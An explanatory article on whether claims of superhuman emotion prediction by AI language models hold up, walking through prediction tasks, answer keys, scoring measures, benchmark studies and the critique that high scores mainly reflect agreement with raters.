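# Are claims of superhuman emotion prediction by AI scientifically valid?

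## What it means to predict an emotion and to check the answer

Emotion prediction is the attempt to infer what a person feels, or will feel, from indirect evidence such as a face, a voice, a piece of writing or an account of what happened. Computer scientists have tried to automate it since Rosalind Picard's work in the late 1990s, which started the field of affective computing. For most of that time, the systems did narrow tasks, such as sorting photographs of faces into a handful of emotions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can also answer questions about why somebody would be upset and what might help. On some tests, they now score higher than people. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, on which human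 test-takers had averaged 56%.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Some think the models have learned how emotions work and now judge them better than most people can. Others say a high score shows only that a model agrees with the raters or test authors who set the answers, not that it knows what anyone felt. A third group doubts the evidence used to infer emotions, especially facial expressions, which they think vary too much between people and situations to reveal a feeling.

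Part of the trouble is that "predicting an emotion" covers several different jobs.

### Four tasks

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amy, a high-school student who wants to go to the local state college. Her parents would prefer a private liberal arts college. The private college accepts her and the state college rejects her.

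Someone could photograph Amy as she reads the letter and ask a viewer, or a program, to name her expression by picking the word that fits her face. In the version Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) used in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, actors speak meaningless sentences in clips of a second or two, and the viewer chooses among twelve emotions. Flykt and colleagues describe the skill as pattern matching, such as seeing the corners of the mouth go up and concluding that the person is happy. A short list of words makes the task even easier. If only one emotion on the list is pleasant, a viewer can choose it just by noticing that the face isn't unhappy.

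A written story is enough to judge what a person in Amy's situation would feel. Gandhi and colleagues describe what she wanted, whether she thought she could influence the decision and what the colleges decided, and then offer four emotions to choose from. They distinguish this task from naming expressions because it requires reasoning about wishes and expectations, which a photograph doesn't show. Because Amy is fictional, she has no actual feeling to check an answer against, so the question is about what people in her position tend to feel.

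Suppose a real applicant receives the same letter and talks about it on camera. Inferring what she felt is a third kind of problem, and psychologists call success at it empathic accuracy. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which William Ickes and colleagues developed in the early 1990s. The speaker watches the recording afterwards, pauses it wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Strangers then watch the recording up to each pause and write down what they think she was thinking or feeling. A guess earns more points the closer it is to her own note. Flykt and colleagues, for example, arranged emotion words in eight groups around a circle and gave two points for a word from the right group, one for a neighbouring group and half a point for a group two steps away.

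Forecasting an emotion means predicting it before the event, which in Amy's case is the letter's arrival. Most research on forecasting concerns people's predictions of their own feelings. Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, studied a case close to Amy's. They asked 178 medical students to predict how happy they would be in the week after learning which hospital training programme had accepted them, then asked how happy they were when that week came. The students predicted the intensity of their happiness better than how often they would feel it or how long it would last.

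Decent evidence suggests that recognising expressions and empathic accuracy are separate skills, at least in people. An earlier meta-analysis, cited by Flykt and colleagues, found that scores on expression-naming tests explained about 7% of the variation in empathic accuracy. Their own study of 101 professionals found an even weaker relationship. For three of the four empathic accuracy scores, the data were at least 30 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one. One likely reason is that the speakers in their recordings smiled while describing bad experiences, which could mislead a viewer who was good at reading smiles. People seem to learn more from a speaker's words than from seeing her. In the experiments that Hodges and Kezer review, people who only heard a speaker did about as well as people who both saw and heard her, while people who saw her but couldn't make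 out her words did worse than people who only read a transcript.

With machines too, a method that is good at inferring current emotions may not be the best at forecasting how they will change. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) describe their winning entry in a contest that used diary-like texts by American service workers, each with the writer's own rating of how they felt. Language models were good at judging how the writer felt at the time of writing. But a small model that used the writer's recent ratings and none of the text was best at predicting the change from one entry to the next.

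### How researchers describe a feeling

The most common way to record an emotion is to name it. Many datasets use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six categories (fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise) plus a neutral one, while others use 27 emotions or more. Longer lists capture more detail but also produce more near misses. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' labels for their own customer-service messages with those of outside annotators, and found that gratitude, joy and relief were often confused. Whether calling someone "sad" counts as an error when they say "disappointed" depends on whether the list has separate labels for the two.

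The alternative is to rate the feeling on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation (many papers call it arousal) runs from calm to excited. If Amy is quietly disappointed, both are low, but if she is furious, her valence is low and her activation is high. Numbers allow partial credit, but a single valence score can hide mixed feelings. Amy may be miserable about the state college and glad that her parents are pleased, and the two feelings can cancel out to a score near zero. *Robust to Which Measure?* (Kim, 2026) reports this problem in a study of 351,734 stories about relationships. The correlation between a story's complexity and its emotional strength was −0.06 when good and bad feelings offset each other in the score, and 0.22 with a measure that kept both.

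A feeling comes from an appraisal, which is a person's evaluation of an event, for instance as wanted or unwanted, expected or unexpected, within her control or outside it. The same letter can therefore leave Amy with different feelings. In the scheme that Gandhi and colleagues take from appraisal theory, she is frustrated if she thought she could influence the unwanted outcome, and disappointed if she thought it was mostly luck. If she feels sure of getting in on her second attempt, she may be more motivated than sad.

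### Where the right answer comes from

Marking a prediction takes a ground truth, the answer that counts as correct. Researchers have several ways of getting one.

Researchers can derive the correct answer from a theory of emotion. In the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, one of the five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, test-takers read that an unpleasant supervisor is leaving Alfonso's workplace and choose among joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The correct answers are based on the appraisal pattern that theory assigns to each emotion. A high score shows that the test-taker's answers follow the theory, but it can't show that the theory is true of people. Theory-based answers sometimes differ from the ones people give. Gandhi and colleagues started with answers based on theory, then asked 567 people the same questions. On one set of stories, the theory matched the most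 popular answer only 41% of the time, while individual participants matched it 69% of the time. The researchers replaced the theory's answers with the most popular ones.

Experts can also write the answer key. Schlegel and colleagues used a companion test about managing emotions. In one question, Surbhi starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the test-taker picks the most effective thing for him to do. Experts chose the correct answer. For Amy, a panel of school counsellors might decide whether she should appeal, talk to a friend or visit the other college. Agreement with the panel is useful evidence if its advice is good, but the answers are not checked against what Amy feels.

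A consensus label pools the judgements of several observers, often by taking the most common one. The popular answers of Gandhi and colleagues are consensus labels, with about 20 people judging each question. Consensus labels dominate affective computing because, according to Schuller, Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues (2026) in *Affective computing has changed*, researchers found self-assessment of inner emotion too subjective and turned to perceived emotion, which takes several labellers to establish. Perceived emotion is the right target for some purposes, such as when a director wants to know whether an actress looks disappointed to an audience. If ten people look at Amy's photograph and eight say "sad", that establishes how she comes across, but she may still feel relieved.

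Self-report is the closest thing to a direct measure of felt emotion, but people forget, choose words loosely and keep things back. Their answers also depend on what they are asked and when. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users labelled 729 of their own posts, but they were asked which emotions they believed the post expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared observers' ratings with speakers' own in two sets of recordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When speakers rated themselves straight after talking, agreement was about 0.3 for valence and zero for activation. When they rated themselves after watching the recording, it was 0.78 and 0.56. Speakers who watch themselves on tape are also observers,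 which could explain the higher agreement, but the second set used actors, which complicates the comparison.

Finally, an experimenter can cause the emotion. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* had people make an offer about how to divide something, predict how they would feel about the reply, and then receive one. In the first experiment, they predicted a reaction of 6.29 to the bad outcome and reported 5.78 when it came. Unlike someone reading a stranger's old post, the researchers knew what had happened to each participant and when, but they still had to ask whether it had produced the intended feeling. The method is also limited to small events, because no ethics committee would let a psychologist send out false college rejections.

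### How the scores work

Suppose 100 students receive rejection letters and 40 of them report disappointment. A model labels 50 of the 100 as disappointed and is right about 30 of those 50.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 30 correct "disappointed" + 40 correct "not disappointed" = 70% |
| Precision | Share of the model's "disappointed" labels that are right | 30 of 50 = 0.60 |
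| Recall | Share of the disappointed students whom the model finds | 30 of 40 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40 |
| Concordance correlation coefficient | 2 × covariance / (sum of the two variances + squared gap between the averages) | Students rate their valence 1, 2, 3 and the model gives 3, 4, 5: 2 × 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.67 + 4) = 0.25 |

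The chance agreement in the kappa row is the agreement expected if each party assigned labels at random but kept its own rate for each label. It equals 0.5 × 0.4 for "disappointed" plus 0.5 × 0.6 for "not disappointed", or 0.50. Kappa matters most when one answer is very common. If 90 of the 100 students were disappointed, a program that always answered "disappointed" would be 90% accurate but have a kappa of zero. Schuller and colleagues address the same problem by averaging recall over the categories, which would give this program a score of 50%.

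The concordance coefficient is used for ratings on a scale. In the table's example, the model ranks and spaces the three students correctly, so an ordinary correlation would be a perfect 1. The concordance coefficient is only 0.25 because the model places every student two points too high.

A single summary score can hide why one group did better than another. In the study by Li and colleagues, language models reached an average F1 of 0.40 against writers' own emotion labels, while human annotators of the same age group, sex and race as the writer reached 0.32. Both had a precision of 0.38, but the models had higher recall, at 0.50 compared with 0.29. The models' predictions were therefore no more likely to be correct than the annotators', but the models found more of the emotions that the writers had marked.

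### Better than which human?

Whether a system is "superhuman" depends largely on which people it is compared with. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how well-known language tests obtained their human scores. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. That score was an average of individuals on one task and a majority vote on others. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour, and those on another answered only 3% of the questions given to the systems. Schlegel and colleagues compared their models' score of 81% with a human score of 56% from earlier studies, whose participants were mostly undergraduates, with some university staff and online workers.

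Models are usually compared with an average stranger who has little stake in the result. A group of strangers is harder to beat. If each of five people has a 60% chance of answering correctly and they err independently, their majority vote is right 68% of the time, and with eleven people it is right 75% of the time. Voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as taking Amy's polite smile for happiness. If the group's most common answer is also the ground truth, the group scores 100% by definition, so a model can beat individual members but not the group.

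Training less clearly helps people judge emotions than play chess, so an expert may not be a harder opponent for an AI than an untrained person. Flykt and colleagues compared therapists with other helping professionals, such as nurses and social workers, and with people in unrelated jobs. The therapists were no better at inferring what the speakers had felt. With just over 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage, but its results don't suggest a large one.

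People have an advantage in reading someone they know. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a 1992 experiment by Stinson and Ickes in which male friends read each other's thoughts better than strangers did, apparently because they remembered earlier conversations, and a 2003 study by Thomas and Fletcher in which dating partners did better than friends. Hodges and Kezer distinguish between general knowledge of how people react and knowledge of one individual. A stranger has only general knowledge, and may reasonably guess that Amy, a student who has just got into a private college, is pleased. Her best friend also knows which college she wanted, which makes it easier to tell whether she is pleased.

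## The case that AI models judge emotions better than most people

Most researchers who think AI models are good at judging emotions claim that a good language model, given a description of a situation, can work out what somebody in that situation probably feels, why she feels it and what might help, and that it will be right more often than the average person. They don't claim that the models have feelings or can tell what a stranger feels by looking at her.

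AI models have beaten the average person on tests with three kinds of answer key: the answers most people give, the answers psychologists derived from theory, and viewers' ratings of their own reactions to a film clip. Some researchers wrote new questions or used unpublished ratings, so the models can't simply have reproduced answers from their training data.

### Reasoning about stories

The college applicant Amy comes from a test that Gandhi and colleagues built to be harder than spotting an emotional word in a text.

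The researchers started with a causal template, a diagram of what influences what. In this template, something happens to a person, she appraises it, the appraisal produces an emotion, and the emotion shows on her face. Half of the stories vary whether the outcome is what the person wanted and whether she thought she could control it. The other half vary whether the outcome is safe for her and whether she expected it. For example, a hiker named Sarah expects pleasant weather but finds snow at the summit.

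A language model then filled in the template. For Amy, it wrote two alternatives each for what she wanted, how much influence she thought she had, and the outcome, which combine into eight versions of the story. In each version, the researchers could hide the emotion, the outcome or either of the two appraisals and ask the reader to infer it from the rest, which makes 32 questions. Repeating each question with a computer-generated face added makes another 32, so 20 stories give 1,280 questions. The model wrote the pieces of each story but wasn't used to assign an emotion to each version. Otherwise, the test would partly have measured whether one model's answers matched another's.

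Many of the questions require inferring causes from feelings. For example, Amy thought she could influence the decision, the state college accepted her, and she is joyful. Which college did she want? A model that had only learned that rejection letters make people sad couldn't answer that.

A model's score is the share of questions on which it chose the most popular answer (the modal judgement). The human score measures how well a typical person's answers match those of the majority of the other participants. The researchers left each person's own vote out of the comparison so that she got no credit for agreeing with herself.

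The first version of the paper, from 2024, tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A later version gives these results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| What the reader had to infer | Average person | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened (safety and expectation stories) | 76.1% | 89.2% | 50% |
| Whether the person thought she had control | 72.8% | 86.8% | 50% |
| What the person felt (stories about goals and control) | 64.0% | 62.3% | 25% |
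| Whether the person thought the outcome was safe | 70.3% | 60.9% | 50% |

The model was clearly ahead on two kinds of question, about level on one and clearly behind on another. The models also lost on some questions that people find easy. When participants had to infer what happened in stories like Amy's, they matched the majority 91.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for GPT-4 and 58.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the models' wins came on questions where people disagreed more. A person loses a point for every unusual answer, so outscoring people is easier than it sounds.

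The 2024 abstract called the models "superhuman" in some conditions. For example, when naming the emotion in the stories about safety and expectation, Claude 3 Opus chose the majority answer 78.8% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the average participant. The later version dropped the word, but not because the models did worse. In the first row of the table, Claude 3 Opus scored 89.1% in 2024, and its successor scored almost exactly the same.

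Both models scored higher on inferring what the person had wanted when they were told to think step by step before answering. GPT-4 rose from 71.1% to 88.6%, and Claude 3 Opus from 71.4% to 77.4%. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that models may get better at judging emotions as they get better at reasoning in general. Faces were less reliably useful. GPT-4 could infer what had happened from a face about as well as from an emotion word, but in the stories about goals and control, Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 79.9% to 60.1% when it had to use the face.

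### Tests of emotional intelligence

While Gandhi's group wrote a new test, Schlegel and colleagues used five that psychologists had already developed for people. In two of them, the test-taker identifies what somebody feels. One is the test with Alfonso and his departing supervisor, and the other uses longer stories in which a person feels two emotions at once or in succession. In one story, Rachel is in the mood to sing and dance before a concert begins, then closes her eyes during her favourite song and wishes the moment would last forever. The test-taker chooses the best pair of words from options such as "joy and pride" and "pleasure and interest".

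The other three tests are about what to do with an emotion. In one, for example, you have just finished a big project and your boss complains that you neglected everything else. You choose two of four thoughts, and score full marks if you avoid the self-blaming and resentful ones. Another test is about handling other people's emotions. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. Your five options include staying to listen, cancelling the meeting and suggesting that you talk later in the week. It is hard to do well on this test just by being nice, because the options represent five ways of handling conflict, including giving way, compromising and standing firm, and each is correct for four of the 20 questions. Somebody who always gave way would score 20%.

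In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave the tests to DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1). Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The human scores in the second column below come from the studies that originally validated the tests, and those in the third column come from people the researchers recruited online for the next phase of their own study.

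| Test | People, original studies | People, new sample | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 60% | 63%* | 78% |
| Understanding blended emotions | 67% | 68% | 85% |
| Managing emotions | 52% | 69%* | 78% |
| Regulating your own emotions at work | 56% | 54% | 86% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 45% | 54% | 75% |

*Short version of the test.

Every model scored far above the original participants' average of 56%. The weakest, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%. The new sample helps check whether the original participants, who were mostly students, were unusually bad at the tests or not very interested in them. The new participants did better, averaging 62%, and on one test the models' lead shrank from 26 points to nine. The comparison is rough because the short versions contain fewer questions, but the models' lead doesn't seem to be due just to a weak original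 sample.

A more serious worry is that the models had seen the answers, since three of the tests have all their questions online. But the models' lead was at least as large on the test of regulating your own emotions, whose questions Schlegel and colleagues couldn't reprint for copyright reasons. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The models also tended to do worse on the questions that people found hard. Across 105 questions, the share of people who answered correctly had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of models that did. The researchers think this may mean that people and models use the clues in a story in similar ways.

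In the second phase, ChatGPT-4 wrote its own version of each test, including the answer key. The researchers reasoned that writing a good question about emotions takes more knowledge than answering one. They first told the model the correct answers to any questions it had got wrong, then asked for a new test, aiming to get the whole test from a single prompt. To check for copying, they had 434 people compare the new scenarios with the old ones. About 12% of the new scenarios were rated highly similar to an old one, and even those differed in their details or in the emotion involved.

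Another 467 people each took an original test and ChatGPT's version of it. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, which the researchers report as statistically equivalent difficulty. But some individual tests differed greatly in difficulty, and these differences cancelled out in the averages. ChatGPT's test on managing emotions was far too easy, with an average score of 93% compared with 69% on the original. Its blended emotions test was much harder than the original, at 47% compared with 68%, and on several questions only a few people chose the answer ChatGPT had marked as correct. Some of those questions may have been difficult, while others may have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

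People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on ChatGPT's version (the average correlation was 0.46), so the two seem to measure something similar. ChatGPT's versions correlated slightly less with other tests of emotional intelligence than the originals did (0.24 compared with 0.32), though the difference could be due to chance. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT can write a good first draft of a test but can't replace the trials that remove bad questions. Producing that draft from a few prompts is impressive, since test developers usually start by interviewing people to collect scenarios.

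### Predicting how viewers react

*GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) used the reactions of real viewers instead of invented characters. Suominen wrote it as a master's thesis at the University of Turku, alongside a journal article by the same research group.

Altogether, 519 people watched short video clips and rated how each one made them feel, using scales from 1 to 9. Of the 48 scales, 34 measured the strength of emotions such as disgust, awe and boredom, and 14 measured broader dimensions such as valence and activation. Each person used nine or ten of the scales to rate 30 to 39 clips, and every clip received ten ratings on every scale.

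The researchers asked GPT-4.1 (from April 2025) how far each clip "makes you feel" each emotion, the same question the viewers answered. Since the model couldn't watch video, they gave it eight still frames and a transcript of any speech. They asked ten times per clip and averaged the answers, because the average matched people's answers better than a single response.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.71 for one set of clips and 0.77 for the other. The viewers' ratings of the clips had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned them in training. The study also included 300 photographs that 124 people had already rated on eight scales, and the correlation for those was 0.80.

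These numbers can be compared with how well people predict each other. In the first set of clips, one viewer's ratings typically correlated at 0.43 with the average of the other viewers' ratings. The average of five viewers correlated at 0.62 with the average of the other five, and GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average of all ten. In the second set, the three correlations were 0.61, 0.79 and 0.79. Suominen concludes that GPT-4 predicts the average reaction better than a single person does, and about as well as, or better than, a group of five.

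The conclusion about single people is well supported, since GPT-4 beat them on 96% of the scales in the first set and 92% in the second. The comparison with groups slightly favors GPT-4, because an average of ten people is less noisy than an average of five. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how agreement grows with more raters, implies that the average of five viewers would have a correlation of about 0.69 with the average of ten others in the first set, and 0.84 in the second. By that estimate, GPT-4 predicted the average about as well as three or four viewers combined would. It was still predicting an average, which is easier than predicting how one particular viewer felt.

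GPT-4 predicted some feelings much better than others. In the second set, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 for disgust but only 0.25 for how focused a clip would make them. It also tended to underrate mild feelings, especially in the clips with dialogue and music. Suominen suspects that the missing sound was partly responsible, since a transcript doesn't convey tone of voice or sad music.

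The thesis also has a brain-imaging part, in which 97 volunteers viewed clips and photographs from the study while lying in a scanner. The researchers looked for brain areas whose activity rose and fell with the ratings of a given emotion. They did this once with the human ratings and once with GPT-4's, then compared the two resulting maps. GPT-4 did not analyze the scans. For the clips, the maps had an average correlation of 0.91, ranging from 0.67 for awe to 0.99 for calmness. For the photographs, the average was 0.97.

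Those very high figures add less to the case than they seem to, because similar sets of ratings will usually produce similar brain maps. Suominen writes that the result was expected. Some of the details were also less reliable than the averages. For anxiety in the clips, under half of the brain areas identified using GPT-4's ratings were also identified using the human ratings. The main benefit is practical, since researchers could use a model to reanalyse old brain scans that nobody can afford to have people annotate again. Collecting the human ratings cost over $3,000 and took 260 hours of people's time, while GPT-4's cost about $100.

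GPT-4 has also done well at predicting the results of a whole experiment. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, the Emotion Expression Collaboration asked models and 119 experts to forecast the findings of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real results at 0.89, the experts' at 0.87, and the older GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. This is good evidence for the proponents because the forecasters had to predict the size of real effects and GPT-4 was compared with experts.

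### Results from newer models

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 are old models now, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, the results depended on the test. In 2024, models scored well below people on a benchmark called EmoBench, according to *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025). In 2025, Schlegel's group found models well ahead of people.

The models of 2026 have mixed results on tests designed to be difficult. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 sentences in which a single event pleases one person and upsets another. In one, Maya wins a store raffle while Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff about the result. The sentences contain no emotion words, and the model has to choose an emotion for each person from a list of ten. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached an average F1 of 67.3 out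 of 100.

The human benchmark uses a different measure. Two annotators who labelled the sentences separately gave the same answer 83.9% of the time for the pleased person and 88.5% for the upset one. On a comparable measure, calculated from its results for each emotion, GPT-5.5 was right about 60% of the time for the pleased person and 77% for the upset one. Its biggest problem was labelling too many people as relieved. Only 42% of the people it labelled as relieved had that label in the answer key, and it correctly identified only 20% of those the key labelled as joyful.

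That gap is real, but it may exaggerate the model's weakness. Joy and relief often differ only slightly, and the two annotators worked from shared instructions and settled the answer key together, so two strangers would probably agree less. Still, *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when it tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on people's accounts of events in their own lives. The stronger models matched or beat human observers on some tasks, but all of them had difficulty with positive emotions.

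Models also have trouble with feelings that people try to hide. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 questions written by experts. On the English questions, GPT-5 recognised 60% of openly expressed emotions but only 32% of hidden ones, and no model recognised more than 38% of the hidden ones. In one example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the junior colleague felt aggrieved, while the answer key lists dissatisfaction or aversion. Many people might agree with the models here, and a low score on a hard test doesn't mean that people would do better.

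### Understanding a feeling without sharing it

Psychologists distinguish between cognitive empathy (working out what somebody feels) and affective empathy (feeling it with them). The case for AI concerns cognitive empathy. Schlegel and colleagues say their results don't show whether a model can simulate affective empathy, and argue that many uses don't need it. For example, a chatbot can give a manager good advice on responding to an upset employee without sharing the employee's feelings.

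Evidence that models are good at cognitive empathy goes back to ChatGPT's early days. In a 2023 study that Schlegel's group cites, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT scored above the general population on a test that asks people to write about how characters in short scenes would feel. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models keep doing better on cognitive than on affective empathy. It also warns that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain, which gives chatbots that write long replies an advantage in such ratings.

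Recognising what someone feels is also different from responding well. In the study by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 was among the best at recognising emotions but ranked last of nine models at responding in Chinese conversations and eighth in English ones. Kimi K2 was worse at recognising emotions but ranked first in the English conversations. In one conversation, a woman described making a candlelit anniversary dinner for her husband, who came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and several solutions. Another model, Doubao, recognised that what hurt her most was her husband remembering the birthday of a colleague's wife.

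*HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people's and models' replies in emotional support conversations, found that the leading models sometimes came across as more empathetic than the average person. But the models relied heavily on a warm, fluent style, while people used a wider range of strategies and drew more on the context.

### Why training on language might teach this

Proponents start their explanation with the models' training text. In novels, advice columns and forum posts, people often describe what they wanted, what happened and how they felt. A model can better predict the next word in such an account if it has learned that someone who loses a promotion to a friend may be both pleased and bitter. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a person interprets an emotional situation using her own knowledge and experience, while a model can draw on far more material than anyone could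 experience or read.

Proponents also argue that models are more consistent than people. People get tired, have moods and sometimes misread others on purpose, such as when the truth would threaten a relationship. A model can apply the same knowledge every time. This consistency seems more likely to give models an advantage in everyday life than on a test, where people are presumably trying to get the answers right.

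A third idea is that skill with emotions is a by-product of general ability. Newer language models are better than older ones at working out what somebody falsely believes, and Schlegel and colleagues think emotional intelligence may improve in the same way. The improvement Gandhi's group got from step-by-step reasoning fits this idea, as does the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in forecasting the emotion experiment's results. But GPT-5.5 has trouble with joy and relief, which suggests that general ability isn't enough to judge every emotion well.

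None of this fully explains how models judge emotions. Gandhi and colleagues list several open questions: how a model represents its knowledge of emotions, what training data it needs, and how much it learns from initial training on huge amounts of text versus later training that shapes its behaviour. Schlegel and colleagues call the models black boxes and warn that a change in training could make a future version worse.

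The proponents also acknowledge other limits. Gandhi's test covers 20 scenarios and four of the 47 kinds of appraisal that researchers have identified. Schlegel's tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and an answer that works there may be wrong elsewhere. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of the test about Alfonso, and adds that naming an emotion correctly doesn't show that a model would then do something helpful. Suominen had only ten ratings per clip on each scale, too few to test whether GPT-4 is more accurate for some cultures than others. GPT-4 also refused to rate a few of the clips and photographs, mostly those with sexual content, blood or wounds, so the results may not apply to some of people's strongest reactions.

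Schlegel and colleagues are most cautious about real conversations, which are messier than test questions. Studies of language models often use single prompts, and small changes in wording can cause a model to make mistakes. Real people also leave out much of what a test story provides. The story about Amy states which college she wanted and how much influence she thought she had, but someone talking to her would have to ask about these things or guess them.

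## The case that the scores measure agreement among raters

Critics of these results mostly accept the scores but dispute what they show. The answer keys come from raters, experts or a theory, so a model could score very well by learning what people tend to say about emotions, even if it were no better than humans at identifying what a particular person feels.

This criticism explains some of the models' lead but not all of it, and a simple example shows roughly how much.

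### How far a popular answer goes

Suppose a large group of people read a version of Amy's story and each choose one of four words for how she feels. 64% choose "disappointed", and 12% each choose "frustrated", "sad" and "resigned". The researchers then make "disappointed" the correct answer.

A person drawn at random from the group will match that answer, "disappointed", 64% of the time. Three people who vote, and break ties by drawing lots, will match it about 76% of the time. At least two of them choose it in 70.5% of cases. In another 16.6%, all three choose different words, including "disappointed". It wins a third of those draws, which adds 5.5 points. A program that has learned to always give the most popular answer scores 100%.

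If the task is instead to guess what one particular member of the group said, the program is right 64% of the time. A second person is right about 45% of the time, because both people choose "disappointed" 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64) and the same less popular word 4% of the time (3 × 0.12 × 0.12).

| Who answers | Matches the most popular answer | Matches one person drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
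| One person | 64% | 45% |
| Three people voting | 76% | 52% |
| Five people voting | 86% | 56% |
| A program that always gives the most popular answer | 100% | 64% |

The program beats a single person by 19 points even at guessing what an individual said. But neither can do better than 64% from the story alone, because 36% of the group chose another word and nothing in the story identifies them. The same limit would apply if the group were rejected applicants reporting their own feelings. The program does better because it leaves out the quirks and slips that make one person's answer differ from the typical one, though it has no more information about Amy than the group does.

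The numbers in the example are close to real ones. When participants in the study by Gandhi and colleagues named the emotion in stories like Amy's, they matched the majority 64% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched it 62% of the time, so on those questions it scored far below the perfect program and had no lead over people. It did lead when inferring whether the character felt in control, at 87% compared with 73% for the average person. If every one of those questions split people 73 to 27, the majority vote of five people would also have scored about 87%. Under the same assumption, Claude would have matched a randomly chosen participant's answer about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for another participant and a highest possible score of 73%. Its lead would shrink from 14 points to six or seven.

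The way researchers run the models adds to the effect. Gandhi's group used the most predictable setting, at which a model gives its most probable answer. People have no such setting, so the study compared each model's most probable answer with one that a participant might not have given on another day. In a fairer test, the researchers drew 20 varied answers from each model and compared their spread with the spread of people's answers. The models came closer to the human spread than an even split between the options would have. This suggests that they have learned something about how opinion divides as well as which answer is most popular, although an even split is an easy standard to beat.

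The answer key can also be wrong about what most people think, which lowers the models' scores. About 20 people answered each question. If 55% of the population would choose one of two answers, a sample of 20 will favour the other answer about a third of the time, counting half of the ties. A model that always predicted the population's majority answer would be marked wrong in those cases.

### Who decides what is correct on an emotional intelligence test

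The five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used don't take their answers from a popular vote. Psychologists moved away from that method because they had argued for years about whether it could establish a correct answer.

Much of the argument was about the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), long the main test in the field. Its consensus key scores each answer by the share of earlier test-takers who gave it. If 40% of them saw moderate sadness in a face and 20% saw strong sadness, "moderate" scores 0.40 and "strong" scores 0.20. The test also has an expert key, based on the answers of 21 emotion researchers who volunteered at a conference. Austin (2010) reports in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence* that scores from the two keys correlate at 0.93 to 0.98.

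That may mean the public gets emotions right, as supporters can argue, or only that the researchers shared everyone else's everyday intuitions, in which case they don't provide an independent check. Austin contrasts both keys with those of ordinary intelligence tests, where logic or a known fact determines the answer. Under a consensus key, people also can't score well for noticing what most others miss. If only one person in ten recognizes that a smile is forced, that person scores 0.10 for the correct answer.

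Austin's own experiment gives some reason to worry. In it, 135 students took the MSCEIT and then judged faces that blended two photographs, such as 70% anger and 30% fear. The correct answer was whichever emotion made up more of the blend, so it didn't depend on agreement among raters. Students who scored well on the MSCEIT's section on perceiving emotions were no better at judging the blends, although those who scored well on its section on understanding emotions did better. The two perception tasks differ in format, since people taking the MSCEIT rate how much of each emotion a picture conveys. Still, Austin concludes that the perceiving section doesn't measure emotion perception as most people would understand it.

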